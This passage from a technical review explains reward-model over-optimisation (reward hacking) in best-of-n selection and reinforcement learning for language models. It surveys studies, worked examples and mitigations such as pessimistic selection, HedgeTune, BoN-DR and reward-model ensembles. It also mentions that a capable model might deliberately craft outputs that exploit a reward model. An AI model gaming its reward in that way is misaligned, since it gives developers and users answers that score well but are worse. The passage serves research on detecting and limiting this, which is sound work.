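For reinforcement learning against the same proxies, a different formula fitted best:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients are separate from those for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$, at a height of $\beta d$. With the invented values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is 0.90, reached after about 20 nats. At 2.78 nats, where best-of-n peaked at 0.83 in the earlier example, the gold reward here would be only 0.66.

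In the measured curves, it likewise took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and far more to lower it. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because it only selects from that model's samples. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the previous one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

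KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimise. A change in style adds to the divergence even if it has no effect on quality, and a small change in the right place can greatly affect behaviour. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but eventually reached a higher gold reward.

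Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty that developers commonly add during training. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

In school mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so no stand-in for people is needed. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), introduced the GSM8K problems and found a decline there too. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions and sampled 100 for each training problem. A second network, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer. At test time, the system returned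 the candidate with the highest verifier score.

In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in most experiments, which gave most of the benefit with less computation.

Two other details of the experiment make this explanation plausible. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached it through faulty reasoning still counted as correct. Also, a large solution generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning. Wrong solutions can also contain such clues.

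Programmers often use a different check, unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and accept or reject it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep sampling programs until one passes. They used short Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and ran much more extensive tests on the accepted programs. One task was to keep only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

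Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability $p$ and is wrong but passes the tests with probability $f$. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f},$$

however many attempts came before it. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but they can't raise accuracy above this limit. Weaker models had higher rates of wrong programs among those that passed. For several of them, even unlimited attempts would leave accuracy below what GPT-4o achieved with one.

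Accuracy levels off in this setting and never falls. True quality declines only when wrong programs are penalized. In an invented set of tasks, half are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt is correct 80% of the time and wrong but accepted 1% of the time. On a hard task, those rates are 1% and 4%. A correct program is worth 1, an accepted wrong one is worth −4, and giving up is worth 0.

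| Attempts allowed | Correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.5% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 4.5% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 51.6% | 9.7% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 55.8% | 26.3% | −0.49 |

The system solves most easy tasks within two attempts, so nearly all further attempts are on hard tasks, where a program that passes is probably wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data. With the same penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all. As the number of attempts increased, the rate of accepted errors rose much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

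Because unit tests can't rank the programs that pass, the system never searches for the one with the most inflated score. A reward model ranks candidates, and its accuracy can fall even when mistakes carry no extra penalty.

### Newer reward models

A comparison from October 2026 shows how much the result depends on the reward model. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems from three small language models. They selected among these answers with two reward models of similar size, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST-RM-2.1 from the OpenAssistant project and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

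| Reference model | OASST-RM-2.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with $n$ for all three models, but accuracy eventually fell, which a developer looking only at the reward model's scores would have missed. For Gemma, accuracy rose by at least 4.8 points at a smaller $n$, so best-of-256 was already past the peak. For Qwen, accuracy was lower than with a single answer at every tested $n$ above one.

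With Skywork, best-of-256 improved every model, the two weaker ones by a large margin. There is no sign of a serious decline, though accuracy could have peaked slightly higher at a smaller $n$. Since the two reward models are similar in size, the difference probably comes mainly from their training and starting networks. Best-of-256 is only about 4.5 nats from the reference model, less than half the distance that Gao and colleagues tested, so accuracy might still fall with many more candidates.

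The results suggest that a reward model good enough for a weak language model can harm a stronger one. Qwen had less room to improve, and the OASST scores were evidently too unreliable to pick out its few mistakes.

Benchmarks take less compute to judge a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by checking whether the model scored the correct response highest among four. Random choice would score 25%. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84%. It scored 78% on mathematics and 66% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

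Malik and colleagues report that these scores correlate strongly with results from best-of-n selection. The scores predict results from reinforcement learning less reliably, because performance there can drop sharply if the reward model and the trained model come from different model families.

We can't learn much about selection from thousands of candidates by testing with four. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good response. Four random samples include such a response only 0.4% of the time, so the reward model's flaw would hardly affect a four-way test. Best-of-1,000 would return a bad response 63% of the time.

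The correlation between reward models' benchmark rankings and their best-of-n results can also be much weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can reflect the preferences of individual users. It compares the models' ranking on its benchmark with their ranking by best-of-n results. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. For two older datasets adapted to the same purpose, it was 0.09.

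### Noise and unfamiliar responses

The simplest cause of disappointing results is random error. Write the proxy reward as $u=v+e$, where $v$ is the true reward and $e$ is an error independent of it. Responses with high proxy rewards tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. If $v$ and $e$ are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid u]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\,u.$$

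When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 has an expected true reward of only 1. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why the gold reward falls, because in this formula a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

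Independent errors of any size or distribution also can't make best-of-n worse than a single sample on average. For any given error, a better response gets a higher proxy reward, so it is at least as likely to be selected. But Qwen's accuracy with the OASST reward model fell below that of a single answer, so the errors must have depended on the answers, with some wrong ones systematically receiving high scores.

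True quality can decline when selection finds responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and strong selection will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues report seeing such long answers in other experiments. They call this cause extremal Goodhart and think it is mainly responsible for the decline and for the $\beta$ term in their formula.

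A simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues shows how rare responses can make the true reward rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. The simulated language model has 16 common responses, with average true rewards from 0.55 to 0.85, and eight bad ones, with averages from 0.05 to 0.25. The bad responses make up 4% of samples, but the proxy adds 0.65 to their scores, which puts two of them above every common response. With eight candidates, the chance of drawing any bad response is 28%, and selection raises the true reward by 0.07. With 256 candidates, the chance of drawing at least one of those two is 92%, and the true reward falls by 0.39.

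A feature such as length can also be correlated with quality without causing it, and then selecting for length doesn't make answers more informative. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because length would still predict quality in them. The training data would need to include long, uninformative answers.

In all these cases, the language model produces the misleading responses without trying to, but a more capable model might deliberately write responses that exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to do this, and they warn that their formulas might fail for models that can.

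### Light and heavy tails

Even when errors are independent of quality, the result of strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. For example, a distribution in which this probability falls as $1/x^3$ has a heavy tail, while the normal distribution has a light one.

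The next table compares these two cases when true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The normal error also has a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87. The calculations are illustrative, and those for heavy tails are approximate.

| Candidates | Quality of the winner, normal error | Quality of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
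|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With ten candidates, normal and heavy-tailed errors in the reward model produce no visible difference in the true quality of the selected response. With a million candidates, the highest true quality is about 4.9 and the largest normal error is about the same size, so a response needs both high quality and a large positive error to win. The largest heavy-tailed error is around 100, so the response with that error wins whatever its quality, which is on average no better than a random candidate's.

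Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a planner that accepts only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. In both, the error is independent of true quality. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. Best-of-n with a large $n$ behaves similarly, since it also returns only responses with very high proxy rewards.

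They also show that a KL penalty may fail to prevent this problem during training. With the heavy-tailed error above, one response in a billion has an error over 1,000. A model that produced such responses 1% of the time would raise its average proxy reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced errors over a million once in 100,000 responses, it would gain as much with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

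This result doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. But it shows only that such models exist, and reinforcement learning might not find one. Best-of-n would need an enormous number of samples to reach either example, because raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes at least ten million samples.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using an optimisation method. A model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas heavy tails would allow large gains with little divergence. But the search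 covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out much larger errors elsewhere.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem seems to predict no over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They also mention OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

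If the reward model's errors depend on true quality, stronger selection can fail to improve quality even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. About one sample in 800 is then a mediocre response that scores above 6, while only about one in a billion is an outstanding response that does. Strong selection therefore returns mediocre responses almost every time, although much better ones exist.

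## Ways to limit over-optimisation

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to draw fewer candidates, but the best number depends on how often the reference model produces good responses and how accurate the reward model is.

### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine these two quantities in one bound. They measure a selection method against a comparator, which is any distribution over responses that a developer would like to match, such as one that gives only correct answers. The method's regret is the amount by which its average true reward falls short of the comparator's. With $\pi$ for the comparator, $r$ for the proxy reward and $r^*$ for the true reward, both between 0 and 1, they define

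$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],\qquad \varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[(r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right].$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage, and a low value is good. If 10% of the reference model's answers are correct and the comparator gives only those, in the same proportions, then it makes each of them ten times as likely and $C=10$. The reward error $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the reward model's mistakes on ordinary samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

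$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term is the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the error from relying on the reward model. Selection multiplies the probability of a response by a factor $w=nq^{n-1}$, where $q$ is the response's quantile, so the average error on selected responses is the average of $w\,|r-r^*|$ over ordinary samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the average of $w^2$, and that average is at most $n$.

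With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best choice is about 159 candidates.

| $n$ | $C/n$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A regret of 1 is the largest possible, so the bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 candidates. Sampling that many can in fact lead to bad selections. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but has a proxy reward of 1, while the reward model scores everything else correctly and no other response scores above 0.9. Then $\varepsilon=0.01$. Best-of-159 returns a worthless response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

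Huang and colleagues also prove that no method that relies on samples and proxy rewards can guarantee a regret below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.03 in this example, because the reward model may be wrong by that much about the comparator's own responses. Best-of-n can't always get close to this lower limit. In some cases with good coverage, its regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for every $n$, while a better method achieves order $\varepsilon$. In such cases, making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would reduce the regret of best-of-n only a hundredfold.

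The gap mostly closes when no single response is much harder to find than the others. If the comparator never makes any response more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as the reference model does, the first term becomes $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, which shrinks far faster than $C/n$. In the example with 10% correct answers, every ratio is 10, so $C_\infty$ is also 10, and the bound falls to about 0.08 with 46 candidates. But $C_\infty$ can be much larger than $C$. If a comparator puts 1% of its probability on responses that the reference model gives once in 100,000 samples, $C$ can be about 11 while $C_\infty$ is 1,000.

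These bounds explain the peak better than they predict it. For a fairly accurate reward model with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best $n$ is 34 and the bound is 0.88. Actual results are usually much better, because the bounds must cover the worst-case arrangement of errors.

### A pessimistic selection rule

In best-of-n, the number of samples, $n$, controls both how widely the method searches for good responses and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which controls that reliance with a separate setting, $\beta$.

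1. The program draws $n$ candidates and scores them. Suppose that $n=4$, the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\beta=0.1$.
2. It gives each candidate the weight $\max\{0,(r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ and chooses the normalising constant $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Here $\lambda=0.5$, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3.
3. It goes through a set of candidates in random order and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by $(1-\lambda)/\beta$, the weight of a response with a perfect score. Here that maximum is 5, so a candidate scoring 0.6 has a 20% chance of acceptance and one scoring 0.8 has a 60% chance.
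4. It returns the first accepted candidate. If it accepts none, it returns one more sample from the reference model, whatever its score.

The weight is zero below $\lambda$ and rises linearly above it. This rule approximates the distribution that maximises the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$-divergence. The $\chi^2$-divergence is half the average of $(p/p_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over reference samples. It replaces the KL divergence in the usual objective and penalises large increases in probability much more severely. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight of a response can't exceed 11. A KL penalty of the same size uses the factor $e^{r/0.1}$, which is about 22,000 for a perfect score. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-regularised optimum can fail to meet their guarantee whatever penalty the developer chooses.

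The cap on the weights also keeps the guarantee from worsening as $n$ grows. Extra candidates make the estimate of $\lambda$ more accurate and an acceptance more likely, but the cap stays at $1+1/\beta$. In best-of-n, the corresponding cap is $n$. If a worthless response appears once in 10,000 samples and $\beta=0.00316$, the pessimistic rule returns it at most 3.2% of the time, even with a million candidates.

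Once $n$ is large enough, the regret is at most about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The best setting is $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, which makes all three terms equal and so matches the floor up to a constant. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gives the 0.00316 used above, and the method needs several hundred candidates or more. Performance can still fall as $n$ grows if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level.

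The method still needs tuning. If $\beta$ is too large or too small by a factor of ten, the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.35. Drawing ten times too many candidates in best-of-n raises its bound from 0.19 to 0.40, so the two methods are about equally sensitive to a bad setting. The advantage of $\beta$ is that a developer can set it once and then use any amount of computation.

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The table shows the relative change in accuracy when selecting from 8,192 candidates instead of generating a single answer. OASST was the smallest of their four reward models and ArmoRM the largest.

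| Reference model and task | OASST, pessimistic | OASST, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.4% | +3.3% | +26.7% | +21.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +10.3% | −20.1% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With OASST, the pessimistic rule prevented the losses that best-of-n caused on three of the four tests. With ArmoRM, pessimism was unnecessary on some tests, and Mistral gained more from ordinary best-of-n. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed the number of candidates, $n$, for best-of-n. When they also tuned $n$, the two methods performed about equally.

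Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, in which answers were either right or wrong. The comparator could therefore raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which made $C$ and $C_\infty$ equal. They expect a larger difference when graders also judge the quality of a proof, but they left testing this to future work.

### The case for tuned best-of-n

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) partly reply to the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. They argue that squared error is an odd way to judge a reward model that only ranks candidates. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. Developers also train reward models on comparisons, and they often judge the final system by how often people prefer its answers.

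Sriraman and Block therefore measure regret in win rate against a fresh sample from the reference model. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the probability that it puts two random responses in the wrong order, with half a mistake for a tie that should not be one. Without logarithms, their bound for best-of-n is

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_n,\qquad \mathcal{E}_n=\sum_y\max\{0,\;\pi(y)-n\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\}.$$

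The excess $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the part of the comparator's probability that $n$ samples from the reference model can't cover. Suppose the comparator gives one answer half the time, and the reference model gives it 1% of the time. With 10 candidates the excess is 0.5 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.4, and with 50 it is zero. If $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}=0.001$, the bound is 0.41 for best-of-10, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 1 for best-of-1,000.

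The paper also proves that no other method can guarantee a substantially lower regret by this measure. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, although best-of-n can still over-optimise when $n$ is too large. The paper reports no experiments, and its bound is useful only when the reward model is extremely accurate. With a pairwise error of 5%, the bound gives no guarantee for more than 20 candidates.

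To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block suggest a small change to the algorithm. The program draws $n$ candidates, keeps the best $n/M$ of them, rounded up, and returns one of these at random. With $M=64$ and 6,400 candidates, it picks at random from the top 100. As $n$ grows, the rule approaches a random choice from the top 1/64 of everything the reference model might write, which is the threshold method that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n. The bound becomes

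$$\mathcal{E}_M+M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1n,$$

which never worsens as $n$ grows. It is much simpler than the pessimistic rule, since it needs no normalising constant and no rejection step.

However, it gives little reason to draw 6,400 candidates. Under the reward model's ranking, its win rate is at most one percentage point above that of best-of-64, which draws a hundredth as many. A developer who knows the right $M$ could draw about that many candidates instead. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the main method wherever a guarantee for large $n$ isn't required.

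The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose one method returns answers worth 0.6, another returns answers worth 0.9, and both beat 99% of reference samples. Their win rates are almost the same, but their average rewards differ by 0.3. In the first paper, the cases where best-of-n falls short depend on rare responses that greatly affect the average reward but hardly change the win rate. Similarly, a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a large squared error, or make tiny errors that reverse the order of many nearly equal responses.

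Sriraman and Block prove that a low pairwise error can't guarantee low regret in average reward. They also prove that the pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than their own in win rate. The choice between the papers' methods therefore depends on whether win rate or average reward is the better measure of success. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users have mild preferences between acceptable answers, but it is less suitable for medical advice, where one dangerous answer can outweigh many slight improvements. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal under both.

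The comparison also gets harder when the opponent is a stronger system, such as GPT-4, instead of the reference model, because the error term grows by a factor of $L$. This factor is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the opponent's probability to the reference model's, so it could be very large for an opponent that writes very differently.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues look directly for the peak in true reward. They define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a setting that raises both the proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs if, above some value of this setting, the true reward falls while the other two keep rising. They call that value the hacking threshold. The setting can be $n$ in best-of-n, the temperature in soft best-of-n, or the mean $\mu$ in Best-of-Poisson, which draws $\mu+1$ candidates on average.

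For each of these methods, the location of the peak depends only on how true reward varies with the proxy quantile $u$. In best-of-n, the average true reward stops rising when

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive for responses above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$, which become more common as $n$ increases. At $n=64$ these are the top 1.6%. The best $n$ is where the true reward gained by making these responses more common equals the true reward lost by making the others less common. In soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that true reward and proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the selected responses.

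Suppose true quality equals the proxy quantile for the lower 95% of responses, but the top 5% are worthless. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

Performance is 0.45 with one sample, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64. Best-of-Poisson also has a peak, so randomising the number of candidates does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

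HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, solves these equations numerically. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards into quantiles and finds the setting at which the derivative is zero. A developer has to do this only once for each combination of language model and reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded. This seems too strong. Suppose we rank responses by proxy reward, and the true reward is 0.5 for the bottom 90%, 1 between the 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles, 0 between the 0.99 and 0.9999 quantiles, and 1 for the top one in 10,000. The average true reward is then 0.54 for one sample, 0.76 for best-of-20, 0.10 for best-of-1,000 and almost 1 for best-of-100,000, so it turns twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true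 reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy quantile increases, which may be common in practice. Otherwise, a program that stops at the first zero of the derivative may miss a better setting.

In a controlled test, they sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between true and proxy rewards at the top of the ranking. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. They also trained small proxy models on the preferences of a larger reward model. Where hacking appeared, tuning any of the three methods avoided the decline in true reward. Some proxies were so poor that it was best not to use them for selection at all.

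The main difficulty is obtaining the true rewards. The second experiment used true rewards for about ten million responses (12,600 for each of 800 prompts), which was practical only because the larger reward model provided them instead of people. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise use a strong language model as a judge, or try a range of settings and compare the results using human preferences.

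### Estimating the best n from existing ratings

A company with a deployed chatbot usually has records of one answer to each prompt and one rating of that answer. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the value of best-of-n from these records without collecting ratings for new answers.

Best-of-n makes an answer at quantile $q$ of the reward model's scores about $nq^{n-1}$ times as common, so averaging old ratings with these factors as weights estimates the average rating of best-of-n. To estimate $q$, the program samples more answers to the same prompt and calculates the fraction that score lower than the logged one. This method doesn't need the probabilities of whole answers, which commercial services rarely provide.

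Weighting alone is imprecise for large $n$, because a few high-scoring answers supply nearly all the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 rated answers give about as much information as 234 direct tests of best-of-8, but only about eight tests of best-of-256. The researchers' estimator, BoN-DR, therefore adds a model that predicts ratings. For each prompt it calculates

$$\hat m_n+w_n(y)\,\big(r^*(y)-\hat\mu(y)\big),$$

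and then averages over prompts. Here $\hat m_n$ is the average predicted rating of the best-of-n winner, $w_n(y)$ is the weight of the logged answer $y$, $r^*(y)$ is its actual rating and $\hat\mu(y)$ is its predicted rating. If the predictions are too generous, the second term is negative on average and removes the bias. Good predictions leave only small corrections, which makes the estimate more precise.

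In a simulation with deliberately poor predictions, an estimate of the value of best-of-256 based on those predictions alone was off by 0.37, compared with 0.003 for BoN-DR. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, confidence intervals from weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from BoN-DR at $n=256$. In the simulation at $n=256$, however, BoN-DR's intervals were about 20% wider than those from weighting alone.

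A developer could then choose the $n$ with the highest estimate, but the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single answer for each $n$. It picks the $n$ with the highest bound, or uses a single answer if no bound is positive. The bounds account for comparing several values of $n$. With enough data, and at a 95% confidence level, the chosen setting is at least as good as a single answer about 95% of the time.

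Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on the Qwen model with the OASST reward model, a difficult case because drawing more candidates raises the proxy reward but can lower accuracy. Safe Improvement chose a harmful setting less often than the rule that picks the highest estimate, and both did much better than always using 256 candidates. Neither rule can improve a bad reward model, so when no amount of selection helps, the most they can do is recommend generating a single answer.

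### Reward-model ensembles

Another approach is to score each candidate with several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the output layer. They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

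$$\bar r(y)-\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}\big(r_1(y),\dots,r_5(y)\big).$$

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and all give response B 0.9. A has the higher mean, 1.0 to 0.9, because one model gave it 3.0. B has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.4. B also has the higher penalised mean with $\lambda=0.5$, which is about 0.5 for A. The models need a common scale for this to work. If one model scored everything ten points lower than the rest, its score would always be the lowest, and the other four would have no effect on the minimum.

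Coste and colleagues tested the rules on up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. True reward did not decline under either of the two cautious rules. Taking the mean also worked when the training labels were clean, but true reward eventually fell when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved true reward at 12,500 candidates by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models were about as large as the language model.

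The experiment was well suited to ensembles, because random label errors and random starting values tend to produce different mistakes in different models. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all five and the other half is independent, averaging reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. A penalty for disagreement also misses shared mistakes, both here and for web agents with several simulators.

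Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models both for choosing among candidates and for training. But some kinds of reward hacking remained, because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles generalised better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The five models of Coste and colleagues differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining several models from scratch takes far more computation than fine-tuning copies of one.

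Even fine-tuned ensembles need more memory and computation than a single reward model, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. It proposes estimating uncertainty from a single model instead. Choosing each answer from 64 candidates with five models takes 320 scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need fewer resources. In one, the members share most of a network and differ only in their output layers, which makes them more alike and probably makes shared errors more common. In another, each member has a small set of extra trained weights, known as LoRA, and a comparison found this more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one, which then needs no more memory or computation to run than a single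 model.

### What each method must know in advance

None of these methods works without some knowledge of where the reward model fails, and they differ in how they get it.

| Method | Setting | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned best-of-n | $n$ | Coverage and reward error, or tests with true rewards |
| Pessimistic rule | $\beta$ | The same, plus an upper limit on the reward |
| Random choice from the top $1/M$ | $M$ | Coverage and pairwise error, or tests with true rewards |
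| HedgeTune | Found by the algorithm | True rewards for many responses |
| BoN-DR with Safe Improvement | Found by the algorithm | One true reward per prompt, and extra samples |
| Cautious ensemble | Sometimes $\lambda$ | Several reward models with different errors |

Developers can't observe coverage or reward error without true rewards, so they still need to take measurements even with the formulas for $n$, $\beta$ and $M$. Among the methods that use true rewards, BoN-DR requires the least. An ensemble can choose among candidates without true rewards, but developers still need some to check whether its members share a serious error. Developers could reasonably use an ensemble to score candidates and Safe Improvement to choose $n$. If the people giving the ratings prefer confident mistakes, every method in the table will treat those mistakes as good answers.

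Using a single setting for all prompts is also a compromise. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first bound above gives about 40 candidates for a question the reference model answers correctly 80% of the time, and about 740 for one it answers correctly 1% of the time. HedgeTune and BoN-DR, as tested, choose one setting for all prompts. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn a different $n$ for each prompt.

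## Whether selection is safer than training on the reward

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can use the same reward model, and both can over-optimise it. But selection is arguably the safer way to use an imperfect reward.

### The case for selection

Selection leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so if a developer discovers that the reward model scores flattery too highly, replacing the reward model takes effect with the next answer. A language model trained on those scores would need more training, and nobody could be sure that this had removed all the effects of the faulty reward.

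The developer can also store all $n$ candidates with their scores and later review the rejected ones. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, contrasts these records with trained weights, which are available but hard to interpret. But the records show only which answer the reward model scored highest, not why.

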